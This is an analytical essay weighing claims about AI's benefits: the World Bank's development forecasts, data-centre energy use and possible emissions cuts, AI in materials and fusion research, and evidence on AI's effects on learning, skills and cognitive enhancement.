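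The method misses people who don't use a phone, and many of the poorest don't own one. It can also misjudge people who do. The World Bank reports that a system of this kind in Bangladesh identified poor households less accurately than traditional methods. Such errors can do more harm than a slightly disappointing tutoring programme, because a family wrongly classed as comfortable may get nothing. Phone data may still be worth using in an emergency, when there is no other list, but governments need a way for people to challenge their exclusion.

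### A century of progress in a decade

These projects are part of the case for a much bigger claim, that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. The World Bank makes this claim in *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), its announcement of this year's *World Development Report*, provided that governments act quickly to close gaps in electricity, connectivity, skills and the quality of institutions.

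The *World Development Report 2026* analyses AI in terms of capabilities, concentration and complements. AI's capabilities are valuable in poor countries because they include skills that few people there have, such as reading a medical scan. Concentration means that a few companies control the best models, which makes everyone else dependent on those companies but saves poor countries the cost of building their own models. Complements are the other things AI needs, such as electricity, local data and trained staff.

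The Bank therefore advises countries to adopt existing AI tools first, then adapt them to local languages and conditions, and only later, if at all, advance to building sophisticated models of their own. The largest American AI companies are expected to spend over $750 billion on infrastructure in 2026, more than the yearly output of many developing countries, so few of those countries could compete with them.

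There is good evidence that AI tools need to be adapted to the places where they are used. An AI tool in Nigeria recommended too many laboratory tests because it was trained on data from rich countries, and a British system for sorting suspected COVID-19 patients performed much worse on data from Vietnam. AI Consult did better partly because Penda spent months adapting it to Kenyan guidelines and Penda's own routines. The tool's design also lets Penda switch to another company's model, which reduces the risk of depending on one supplier.

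The Bank's estimates of how AI will affect jobs are less solid.

| Share of existing jobs | Low- and middle-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| AI could automate | 4.5 per cent | 14.2 per cent |
| AI could make more productive | 16.2 per cent | 18.7 per cent |

On these figures, nearly four in five jobs in developing countries would see little direct effect either way. But the results depend on how much of a job AI must be able to do before researchers count it as exposed, and the Bank notes that a lower cutoff gives higher shares. The report's foreword gives the share of jobs that AI could automate in high-income countries as more than a third, but its overview gives 14.2 per cent. The figures also cover only what AI could do to existing jobs. They don't account for employers' decisions, new jobs, or the factories and call centres that companies might never open in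 poor countries.

### Does the evidence support the headline?

The claim about a century is most plausible if it refers to access to expertise. In 2019, Sub-Saharan Africa had 2.9 doctors per 10,000 people, compared with a world average of 16.7. If the region's figure grew by 2 per cent a year, it would take 88 years to reach that average. A tool that gave every clinic good medical advice within ten years would be much faster. But advice replaces only part of what a doctor does, and the best trial so far found that notes improved but patients' health did not clearly improve.

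The Bank's own forecasts for incomes fall far short of a century of progress. In the most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth in developing countries from 4.1 to 4.9 per cent a year during the 2020s. Ten years at the higher rate would produce as much growth as about 12 years at the lower one. The economy would end up 8 per cent larger than without AI, which would be very welcome.

Rich countries gain much more in the same scenario, with growth rising from 1.2 to 3.6 per cent. People in developing countries would still be better off than without AI, but their economies would catch up more slowly than before. Their output would take about 56 years to double relative to that of rich countries, compared with about 25 years at the old growth rates. The Bank attributes roughly two-thirds of the difference in productivity gains to wider adoption in rich countries, so faster adoption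 in developing countries would narrow that difference.

The headline also depends heavily on the condition attached to it. Closing the gaps in electricity, schooling and government is most of what development has always involved, and a country that did so within ten years would progress rapidly even without AI. Better AI tools make those investments more rewarding, but they don't make a power line or a good school much quicker to build. The countries that need the most preparation have also done little of it. Of the 25 low-income countries, only Rwanda had published a national AI strategy by mid-2026.

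The Bank says definitive evidence that AI is speeding up growth, creating more and better jobs, or improving services at scale "is hard to find". Of 9,762 studies of AI in health care, it counts 57 that tested tools for frontline staff with real patients and providers in places with few resources, and only 17 (less than 0.2 per cent) that measured causal effects on health, quality or efficiency. The headline is therefore best read as a statement of what might be possible rather than a finding.

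### From useful tools to national growth

No trial has measured whether AI tools raise a country's growth, and ordinary trials aren't designed to. They compare people who have a tool with people who don't, within the same economy, so they can miss what happens when everyone has it. If an AI assistant helps one shop win customers from the shop next door, the trial shows a gain even though the town is no richer. If better forecasts help every farmer grow more, crop prices may fall and farmers may earn less than the trial suggested. Trials can also miss benefits that spread to other people, such as when a healthier worker supports a larger family or a well-taught student later starts a company.

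A useful tool can also raise income once without raising growth for long. Suppose farming makes up a quarter of a country's economy and AI advice permanently increases farm output by 5 per cent. The economy would grow by an extra 1.25 per cent in total while the tool spread, then return to its old rate of growth. To reach the 8 per cent in the Bank's best case, the country would need about six such improvements within ten years. To keep growing faster after that, it would need further improvements every decade.

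AI could bring repeated improvements if models keep getting better and cheaper. Between late 2022 and late 2024, the price of using a model as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT fell from about $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (pieces of text). But the model used in Kenya already cost only 4 cents a patient, and its benefits seem to have been limited more by testing, treatment and whether officers took the advice.

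Governments could learn more by introducing a tool in randomly chosen districts first, then tracking incomes, prices and business closures across each district for several years. This would capture the effects of local competition and some of the benefits that spread beyond the tool's users, though not effects on the whole country. It would take much longer than the tutoring trial in Nigeria, which lasted six weeks, or the Penda study, which followed patients for two weeks. The growth that lifted most of East Asia out of extreme poverty took decades.

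## Will AI speed the move to clean energy?

Running AI takes electricity, much of which still comes from coal and gas, while some of its uses help people burn less fuel. Data centres are already using the electricity, but most of the fuel savings are projections that depend on companies and households adopting tools few of them have yet.

### How much electricity AI uses

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026). The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives 485 TWh for 2025 and projects about 950 TWh for 2030. The agency's newer *World Energy Outlook 2026* projects 1,000 TWh and attributes about 75 per cent of the increase to data centres built for AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees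 $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

The world used 28,200 TWh of electricity in 2025 and will use 33,600 TWh in 2030, according to the IEA forecasts in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. If data centres use the projected 950 TWh in 2030, their share would rise from 1.7 to 2.8 per cent, and they would account for about 9 per cent of the growth. The effect is much larger in some places, such as the United States, where data centres should drive about half of the growth in demand this decade, according to Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026).

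These figures cover all data centres, including those that store email or stream films. Spencer and Singh expect AI-focused centres to use about 465 TWh in 2030, roughly half the total.

The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Answering every internet search with a simple AI text query would now take less than 4 TWh a year. But people are also moving to uses that need more energy. Spencer and Singh estimate that the chips use about 0.05 watt-hours to produce a text answer from a medium-sized model, and about 50 for an agent that reasons through several steps. Someone who switches from the first to the second uses a thousand times as much electricity per task, which would cancel three years of tenfold improvements. Cheaper tasks also encourage people to run more of them. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued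 in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

The table shows where data centres get their electricity, in per cent, from the IEA's *Energy supply for AI*.

| | Coal | Gas | Renewables | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 30 | 26 | 27 | 15 |
| United States | 15 | Over 40 | 24 | 20 |
| China | Nearly 70 | A few per cent | Nearly 20 | Nearly 10 |

The IEA expects renewables to supply nearly half of the growth in data centres' electricity use to 2030, and gas and coal to supply over 40 per cent. It expects gas to add more than renewables in the United States, and coal and renewables to add nearly 90 TWh each in China.

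These figures count the power that data centres physically use, which is dirtier than the power the companies contract to buy. A company can buy as much solar power over a year as its servers consume, but at night the servers still run on whatever the local grid supplies. The contracts do help pay for new solar and wind farms, and technology companies signed about 40 per cent of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025.

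Generating electricity for data centres emitted about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024. The IEA projected in 2025 that this would reach about 300 million tonnes in 2035, and in 2026 it raised the figure to around 350 million. The higher figure is equal to less than 1 per cent of the world's energy emissions in 2025.

### How much AI could cut emissions

Several groups have estimated what AI could save.

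| Estimate | Year | Annual cut, billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and PwC | 2030 | 1 to 2.5 |
| Google and BCG | 2030 | 2.6 to 5.3 |
| IEA | 2035 | 1.4 |
| Stern and colleagues | 2035 | 3.2 to 5.4 |

The first two come from companies that sell AI or advice about it, and Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Green and intelligent* that neither was peer-reviewed.

The IEA's figure in *AI and climate change* assumes that industry, transport and buildings widely adopt existing AI tools, and it leaves out any breakthroughs. Better control of heating and cooling, for example, can save around 10 per cent of a building's energy, and better routes and driving can save 5 to 10 per cent of a vehicle's fuel. However, the IEA says there is currently no momentum towards such wide adoption.

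Stern and colleagues, from the London School of Economics and the consultancy Systemiq, studied electricity, meat and dairy, and cars. They rated the affordability, attractiveness and accessibility of each low-carbon product on a five-colour scale. They then matched the ratings to the adoption paths of earlier technologies, and judged how much AI would improve the ratings by 2035. The result therefore depends heavily on those judgements, and the data behind it are not public.

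| Source of the cut | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Cars | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total, billion tonnes a year | 3.2 | 5.4 |

More than half of the high estimate comes from food. That part depends on AI making alternative proteins tastier and as cheap as meat and dairy, so that they take 27 to 50 per cent of the market by 2035, compared with 8 to 14 per cent without AI. Electricity and cars, the parts that concern clean energy, contribute at most 2.4 billion tonnes.

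The electricity figure relies on AI raising the output of solar and wind farms by up to 20 per cent for the same capacity. The paper cited for this is about wind power, and solar seems unlikely to gain as much. If a solar farm loses 5 per cent of its potential output because the grid can't take it, perfect grid management would raise its output by only about 5 per cent. Part of the figure for cars also depends on AI finding cheaper battery materials soon enough to affect sales by 2035.

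### Savings that depend on adoption

AI's savings have to exceed its own emissions before it helps the climate at all. If companies and households achieve a share *a* of the IEA's potential savings, and a share *r* of those is lost because people respond by using more energy, the net cut in 2035 in millions of tonnes is

1,400 × a × (1 − r) − 350

AI breaks even when *a* is 25 per cent if none of the savings are lost, or 36 per cent if 30 per cent of them are lost. If half of the potential is achieved and 30 per cent of the savings are lost, the net cut would be 140 million tonnes, or about 0.4 per cent of today's energy emissions.

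The formula treats AI as one technology, but most of the tools that save energy are small, specialised models. Spencer and Singh note that these typically use many orders of magnitude less energy than the largest models. Most of the 350 million tonnes will come from other uses of data centres, such as chatbots, video and business software, so a country could get most of the savings without most of the emissions.

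Reaching even a quarter of the potential would take a lot of work. An AI tool can't manage equipment that isn't connected to it, and only 43 per cent of the world's electricity meters and 10 to 15 per cent of its gas meters are smart. Energy companies told the IEA that a lack of digital skills was their biggest barrier. In many countries, regulators also let electricity companies earn a fixed return on what they invest, so a company makes more money from an expensive project than from a cheaper one that does the same job. At a return of 8 per cent, a $100 million power line earns the company $8 million a year, while $5 million of software that could replace it earns $400,000.

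### Rebound effects and oil production

People often respond to savings by using more energy, which is called a rebound effect. Suppose AI cuts the fuel a car needs per kilometre by 10 per cent. If its owner then drives 5 per cent further, fuel use falls by only 5.5 per cent. If the car drives itself and its owner uses it instead of the train, so that it travels 15 per cent further, fuel use rises by 3.5 per cent. The IEA cites self-driving cars as an example of how rebound effects could cancel out the gains. Stern and colleagues leave rebound effects out of their estimate, though they note that some could be helpful, such as spare energy going to carbon capture.

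Economic growth could have a larger effect. The IEA estimates that growth due to AI could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1 to 4 per cent, while wide adoption of energy-saving AI tools would save about 3 per cent of the energy that people and businesses consume. The two could roughly cancel out. The increase is fairly small because the IEA expects most of the growth to come from office-based services in rich countries, which use little energy per dollar of output. If poor countries shared more fully in the growth, they would need more energy for homes, factories and transport, so limiting climate change would depend even more on clean energy.

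AI also helps companies find and produce oil and gas. Burning a barrel of oil releases about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If AI raised world oil production by a million barrels a day, about 1 per cent, the extra oil would emit roughly 157 million tonnes a year, or 11 per cent of the potential savings the IEA estimates. The real increase would be smaller, because the extra supply would lower prices and push some other producers out of the market. AI can also make oil and gas production cleaner by spotting methane leaks in satellite images, so companies can repair them sooner. None of the main estimates shows whether AI's overall effect on the industry will be good or bad for the climate.

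### Running grids with more wind and sun

AI already helps operators run electricity grids, with measurable results. Supply has to match demand at every moment, so operators keep other power plants ready in case the wind drops. If a wind farm's forecast can be wrong by 30 megawatts, the operator might keep 30 megawatts of gas power in reserve. Cutting the error by 15 per cent would reduce that reserve to 25.5 megawatts. In Chile, an AI model has made forecasts up to 15 per cent more accurate than the previous industry standard, and the grid now wastes less wind power. DeepMind reported in 2019 that its forecasts had raised the value of wind power by about 20 per cent. The power was worth more because its owners could promise deliveries in advance, not because the turbines produced more.

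AI can also shift demand to times when power is plentiful. One system adjusts heating and cooling in 250,000 buildings in eight European countries. When the grid is short of power, it can cut demand by an average of 8 kilowatts per building, for a total of 2 gigawatts, about the output of two large nuclear reactors.

AI could also help existing power lines carry more electricity. Operators often set a line's limit for a hot, still day, when it is most likely to overheat. With sensors and AI forecasts, they can safely send more power through it when the weather is cool or windy. The IEA estimates that wide use of existing AI applications in the electricity sector could free 175 gigawatts of transmission capacity and save up to $110 billion a year. Freeing capacity on existing lines may be AI's most useful near-term contribution, since new lines take years to build.

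### Finding new materials

Better batteries and solar cells may need new materials, and DeepMind's GNoME is the best-known attempt to find them with AI. It starts with known crystals and changes their ingredients or structure to create candidates. A neural network then estimates each candidate's energy, because a crystal tends to break down if its atoms would have less energy as a mixture of other compounds. The researchers checked the promising candidates with slower physics calculations and used the results to retrain the network. In 2023 they reported 2.2 million new structures, of which about 380,000 looked stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of them.

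The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's results in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024) and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were minor variations on known materials, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. Besides being stable, a battery material has to conduct well, survive thousands of charges and be cheap to make, and GNoME was not designed to test for most of that. Stern and colleagues cite its 2 million structures as a sign of how much AI can speed up discovery, without mentioning these objections.

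The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, tried to make predicted materials. AI proposed recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and software used X-ray measurements to identify the products. In 2023, its team reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues re-examined the measurements and concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) that the lab had found no new materials. In about two-thirds of the claimed successes, it had probably made a known compound in which some atoms were arranged at random, and the software had mistaken it for a new, ordered one. The lab is still useful because its robots can make compounds day and night, but someone has to identify the products correctly.

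AI has a better record at narrowing a search. Spencer and Singh describe an American laboratory where AI predicted the properties of possible battery materials 1,500 times faster than the standard physics calculations. The search took a few days instead of years and found a candidate that might cut the lithium in a battery by about 70 per cent. But screening is only the first step, and new energy technologies often take decades to reach the market.

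A widely cited 2024 working paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, seemed to show that AI had made scientists at a large company far better at discovering materials. In May 2025 MIT, where its author had been a doctoral student, announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings, so the paper is not evidence that AI speeds up discovery.

### Controlling fusion plasma

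Fusion power would release energy by joining light atoms, as the Sun does, without emitting carbon dioxide. The most common design is the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnets to hold plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from its atoms. The plasma is unstable, and if it touches the wall it cools and can damage the machine.

In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center used reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error, to train an AI controller in a simulator. The controller then ran a real tokamak in Lausanne, adjusting 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It held the plasma in several shapes and briefly kept two separate plasmas in the machine at once. Engineers normally design a set of controllers for each new shape, so a single system that can learn many shapes could save them a lot of work. In 2024 another team trained an AI system to predict a dangerous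 instability in a San Diego tokamak up to 300 milliseconds ahead and change the settings in time to avoid it.

Later projects are meant to move fusion from experiments to power plants. In October 2025 DeepMind and Commonwealth Fusion Systems announced that they would use AI to plan and control the fusion company's SPARC tokamak, which is designed to produce more energy from its plasma than it takes to heat it. In January 2026 the company announced a digital copy of SPARC, built with Nvidia and Siemens, on which engineers could test ideas. SPARC was not due to start until 2027, so neither announcement could include results from its plasma.

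A fusion power plant needs good control, but it also needs walls that survive years of radiation, a supply of fuel and a price that customers will pay. The IEA includes no savings from fusion in its estimates for 2035.

### Is invention or building the obstacle?

Most of the emissions cuts needed to reach net zero by 2050 could come from technologies already on sale. In its 2023 roadmap, the International Energy Agency expects about 35 per cent of the cuts to come from technologies that are still prototypes or demonstrations. Stern and colleagues cite the roadmap for a share of almost half, but that is the agency's earlier figure. AI's help with invention would matter most if clean energy mainly lacked new technology.

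Delays in getting permits and equipment are holding back those technologies. New projects in many places wait five to ten years for a grid connection, and transformers take two to three years to arrive. By January 2026, large electricity users, mostly data centres, had requested more than 230 gigawatts from the Texas grid, whose record peak demand is 85. Many of these projects will never be built, but engineers still have to study the requests. AI could speed up those studies. For now, though, the AI boom is lengthening the queues and increasing demand for the transformers that clean energy projects need.

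The boom also brings money to technologies that need early customers. Data centre companies had agreements to buy about 25 gigawatts of power from small nuclear reactors at the end of 2024, and 45 gigawatts a year later. The first of these reactors should start around 2030. If they work and get cheaper, other customers will benefit too.

In poor countries, the cost of borrowing can matter more than the cost of the technology. Suppose a solar farm costs $1 million per megawatt, lasts 25 years and averages 20 per cent of its capacity. The table shows the electricity price needed to repay the investors, leaving out maintenance.

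| Return investors require | Price per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent | $40 |
| 13 per cent | $78 |
| 15 per cent | $88 |

If a solar farm is financed at 15 per cent interest instead of 5 per cent, a new invention would have to cut the cost of the farm by more than half to make its power as cheap. High interest rates help to explain why Africa received less than 2 per cent of the world's investment in clean energy in 2023, despite having about 60 per cent of the best solar resources.

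Stern and colleagues suggest that AI could lower borrowing costs by collecting records of how past projects performed, since investors often demand high returns where they have little information. In the example, a fall from 15 to 13 per cent would make the power 12 per cent cheaper. But better data would not remove the real risks, such as a currency that may lose its value or a state electricity company that doesn't pay its bills.

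The 655 million people without electricity mostly need things that already exist, such as solar panels, batteries and power lines. Giving each of them 500 kilowatt-hours a year, enough for lights, phones, a fan and a small fridge, would take about 328 TWh, or two-thirds of what data centres used in 2025. AI can use satellite images to find villages and work out whether a power line or a local solar grid would be cheaper for each. Someone still has to pay for and maintain the equipment, often for customers who can afford only a few dollars a month. At the pace of 2024, when the number without electricity fell by 11.5 million, connecting everyone would take 57 years.

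## Does AI improve human thinking?

Better human thinking is the fourth promised benefit, and it could help with the other three, since better thinkers might find better drugs, batteries and policies. Bostrom and Sandberg (2009), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, count even a notebook as cognitive enhancement but exclude treating disease, because an enhancement improves something that wasn't broken. They admit the line is hard to draw. A healthy person with a poor memory could take an enhancing drug and still remember less than someone in the early stages of Alzheimer's.

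AI could strengthen minds in two ways. People can use it as an aid to thinking, as hundreds of millions already do. Researchers can also use it to develop drugs and implants that change the brain, and genetic tests for selecting the genes it grows from.

An outside aid may improve people's performance while they have it but leave them no more able, or even less able, without it. Schools have long dealt with this problem by banning calculators while children learn arithmetic and allowing them later. In 2009 Bostrom and Sandberg thought that computers could take over storing and finding information, but could not replace the knowledge and strategies people need to use it skillfully. Chatbots now supply much of that knowledge and strategy too, so people can hand over far more of their thinking to a chatbot than to a calculator.

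### What students can do once the AI is gone

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested two AI tutors on nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. One was a plain GPT-4 chatbot. The other used the same model but drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The plain chatbot raised students' grades on maths practice by 48 per cent, and the hint-giving tutor raised them by 127 per cent. When the researchers took the tools away, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI.

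The tutor version largely removed that harm. Students who used it scored 127 per cent higher in practice, but they did not do clearly better than students without AI when they later worked alone. If a class without AI averaged 40 marks out of 100 both in practice and afterwards, the tutor group would have averaged 91 in practice and then about 40 alone. A teacher who saw only the practice marks would greatly overestimate what the tutor group had learned.

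Three later studies used the same basic design with adults. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) paid people online to solve fraction problems with access to GPT-5, then removed it without warning for the last three problems. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had programmers learn an unfamiliar code library with or without an AI assistant. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study a new topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Students in half of the rooms could use ChatGPT. The table shows average scores, in per cent, on later tests that everyone took without AI.

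| Test without AI | Had AI earlier | Never had AI |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, first fractions experiment | 57 | 74 |
| Liu and colleagues, second fractions experiment | 71 | 77 |
| Shen and Tamkin, programming quiz | 50 | 67 |
| Contractor and Reyes, same day | 64 | 56 |
| Contractor and Reyes, a week later | 54 | 50 |

The first fractions result exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could solve three by copying the AI's answers, so more of them stayed in the sample than in the group without AI. In the second experiment, everyone took a short test without AI beforehand, and the gap was 6 points, down from 17 in the first. Participants also earned the same whatever they scored and could skip any problem. Some of the remaining gap may therefore reflect a lack of effort, which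 matters less if people would try harder when something was at stake.

The programming study had only 52 participants, according to *Brainrot* (2026), a position paper on the loss of skills. But it comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the opposite result. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be chance. It did worst on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check an AI's work.

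Contractor and Reyes found the opposite effect, though their test had only five questions. Students in the AI group scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on the first test, but they were also more likely to break the rules, and leaving out those who admitted it cuts the gain to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules a week later, when the gain was 0.21, although a difference that large would turn up by chance about 7 times in 100 if AI had no effect. Contractor and Reyes also averaged the results of 14 other experiments and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile. The claim that AI generally stops people learning is therefore wrong.

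### Asking for answers or for explanations

Much of the disagreement between these trials seems to come from what people asked the AI to do. In the second fractions experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they mainly asked for answers, and these people later solved 65 per cent of the problems without AI. Those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people who never had AI. Among the undergraduates, the few who had ChatGPT write for them handed in essays 1.5 standard deviations better than the control group's, but the essays they wrote unaided a week later were no better than anyone else's.

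These comparisons are suggestive at best, because people chose how to use the AI and lazier students may have chosen to copy. Only 9 per cent of the students who used AI, or about seven people, copied their essays. Experiments that steer people towards one kind of use are better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six, and in four of them the people steered towards learning with the AI did better on later tests, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), how much reasoning people did themselves predicted their later skill better than how often they asked for help. People also asked for help more often when they had to give up less to get it, which suggests that making help slightly harder to get could be useful.

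The effect probably also depends on the kind of task. People learn fractions by working through problems, so an AI that solves the problems for them takes away the practice they need. But someone reading about carbon capture for the first time may gain more from a clear explanation than from another 10 minutes of struggling with the text.

Contractor and Reyes kept study time the same for both groups, but students at home can stop early. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026) used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths programme, to compare word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that involve drawing on a graph, which are harder to give it. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning word problems fell by 26.9 per cent. It fell by 31.3 per cent in high schools and 9 per cent in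 middle schools, and there was no detectable fall among ten-year-olds.

Students spent less time but also did worse on later supervised questions, according to *PAUSE* (2026), which describes a tool for reflecting on one's use of AI. This suggests that they learned less. The records cover years of real schoolwork, which no trial does. However, FutureEd notes that the study has not been peer reviewed, and Cosyn and Kurd-Misto work for McGraw Hill, which sells ALEKS.

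AI tutoring looks better where adults choose the tool and supervise its use, as they did in the Nigerian after-school trial. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) found that LearnLM, Google's AI model for teaching, helped students in British classrooms correct their misconceptions as well as human tutors did. The study did not measure whether the corrections lasted.

### Losing skills that people already had

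Students who copy answers from AI don't learn the skill themselves. There is less evidence on whether experts who use AI lose skills they already have. The best-known study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), followed doctors at four Polish centres who look for bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found such growths in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI. If AI caused the whole drop, doctors working without it missed growths they would previously have found in about 6 of every 100 patients. But the study compares two periods, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between them.

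A much more famous study provides far weaker evidence. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT measured electrical activity in the brains of 54 people as they wrote essays. Those using ChatGPT showed the weakest connections between brain regions, remembered less of what they had written and felt less ownership of it. Some of the effects seemed to persist when they later wrote without AI, but *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that only 18 people took part in that session. In a comment on the MIT paper, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) also criticise its analysis of the brain recordings, inconsistencies in its results and the difficulty of reproducing them.

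Even if the study had no flaws, it would not show that ChatGPT damages the brain. People have less to do when a tool does part of a task, so lower brain activity is expected. The finding about memory is more worrying, but forgetting an essay does not mean that a person has lost the ability to write.

Nobody knows yet how far AI is eroding skills across whole populations. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that this is hard to find out because experiments that measure what people learn are small and short, while AI companies' records cover millions of people but show only how they use AI, not what they can do without it.

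### Why a person with AI can do worse than AI alone

For many purposes, how well people think without AI doesn't matter, because they will have it with them. A patient wants the right diagnosis, whether it comes from the doctor or the AI. But adding a person to an AI system often makes the result worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined over 100 experiments and found that human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Teams did better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

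Most of the AI in those experiments was older and couldn't generate text. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, enough to lift an average performer to about the 70th percentile. But in experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

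Suppose an AI system gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time and a doctor 70 per cent. If the doctor overrules the AI in a random fifth of cases, the team is right in 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 86 per cent of them, which is much better than the doctor alone but worse than the AI alone. If the doctor instead caught half of the AI's mistakes and accepted the rest of its answers, the team would be right 95 per cent of the time. A person improves on the AI's results only by knowing when to disagree with it, which is hard, as the clinical officers in Kenya showed when they often ignored good warnings. It will get harder if people who learn their trade with AI never become good at spotting errors.

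Teams in the newer analysis did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Dividing the work this way may be more promising than having a person approve every answer, though the studies that did so may also have differed in other ways. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, so the finding about teams is much less secure than the finding that AI helps people. AI agents searched for studies and extracted the data for the analysis, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work.

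### Drugs and brain implants

AI-assisted research could change what people can do unaided, as Amodei expects. In 2009, Bostrom and Sandberg estimated that biomedical methods usually improve performance on typical tests by 10 to 20 per cent. Training in memory techniques could improve performance on a narrow task tenfold or more, but a drug that improves working memory helps with every task that uses it.

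Modafinil, a drug for the sleep disorder narcolepsy, improved working memory in healthy volunteers, especially weaker performers. It also helped tired doctors and pilots stay alert, though after 48 hours without sleep a nap worked better. Enhancement can also have drawbacks. A genetic modification that improved memory in mice also made them more sensitive to some kinds of pain.

AI might suggest better molecules, but a drug for enhancing healthy people would be harder to get approved than a medicine, because regulators weigh a drug's risks against the disease it treats. Bostrom and Sandberg note that companies had developed every enhancing drug on the market when they wrote to treat some illness, and that the benefit to healthy people was a lucky side effect. Healthy users also have less reason to accept rare harms, so trials would need to be at least as large as those for medicines.

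Implants have achieved more, though for people who have lost an ability. Cochlear implants give some deaf people a sense of hearing. In 2024 Card and colleagues described a man left barely able to speak by motor neurone disease. Electrodes recorded his brain activity as he tried to talk, and AI software turned the recordings into text with about 97 per cent accuracy, at roughly 32 words a minute.

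That is life-changing for him, but it is only about a fifth of the speed of ordinary conversation. The implant conveys sentences his brain has already composed, so a faster version would let him say more but wouldn't help him think of better things to say. Bostrom and Sandberg argued that healthy people could get most of what an implant offers more cheaply and safely with their eyes, fingers and voice. This still seems right while implants require brain surgery. An implant that improved memory or reasoning beyond the normal range would be a different kind of device, and progress in restoring speech is only weak evidence that anyone can build one.

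### Choosing among embryos

Genetic selection could in principle raise ability beyond what a family would otherwise expect. Parents using IVF often have several embryos. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and add up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait such as IQ, and the parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score. The expected gain over an average embryo, in IQ points, is roughly

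k × 15 × √(R²/2)

where 15 points is the standard deviation of IQ and R² is the share of differences in IQ that the genetic score explains. It is halved because embryos from the same parents differ less than strangers do. The number k is how far the best of a group tends to stand above the average, which is 0.56 standard deviations for two embryos, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

| Share of IQ differences the score explains | Best of 2 | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
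|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 4.2 | 8.7 | 11.5 |
| 15 per cent | 2.3 | 4.8 | 6.3 |
| 5 per cent | 1.3 | 2.8 | 3.7 |

In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom projected a gain of about 11.5 points from selecting among ten embryos. That matches the top row and would require a genetic score far better than any that existed. In 2019 Karavani and colleagues used realistic scores and expected about 2.5 points. They also warned of a wide spread around the average, so the chosen child could easily turn out less able than a brother or sister would have been.

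The gain from choosing embryos grows with the square root of how much a genetic score explains, so a score that explains three times as much raises the gain by only about 70 per cent. Real gains would also be smaller than the table's, because some chosen embryos don't lead to a birth and because genetic scores partly reflect the homes that parents provide, which embryos from the same family would share. AI could find patterns in genetic data that current methods miss, but it would still need DNA and test results from very large numbers of people. Editing a few genes would achieve little, because Bostrom and Sandberg report that each known variant explains less than 1 per cent of the differences in intelligence.

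The results would also come slowly. A child born from a selected embryo in 2027 would turn 20 in 2047. By then, the AI tools available to everyone may have made far more difference than a gain of 2.5 IQ points could.

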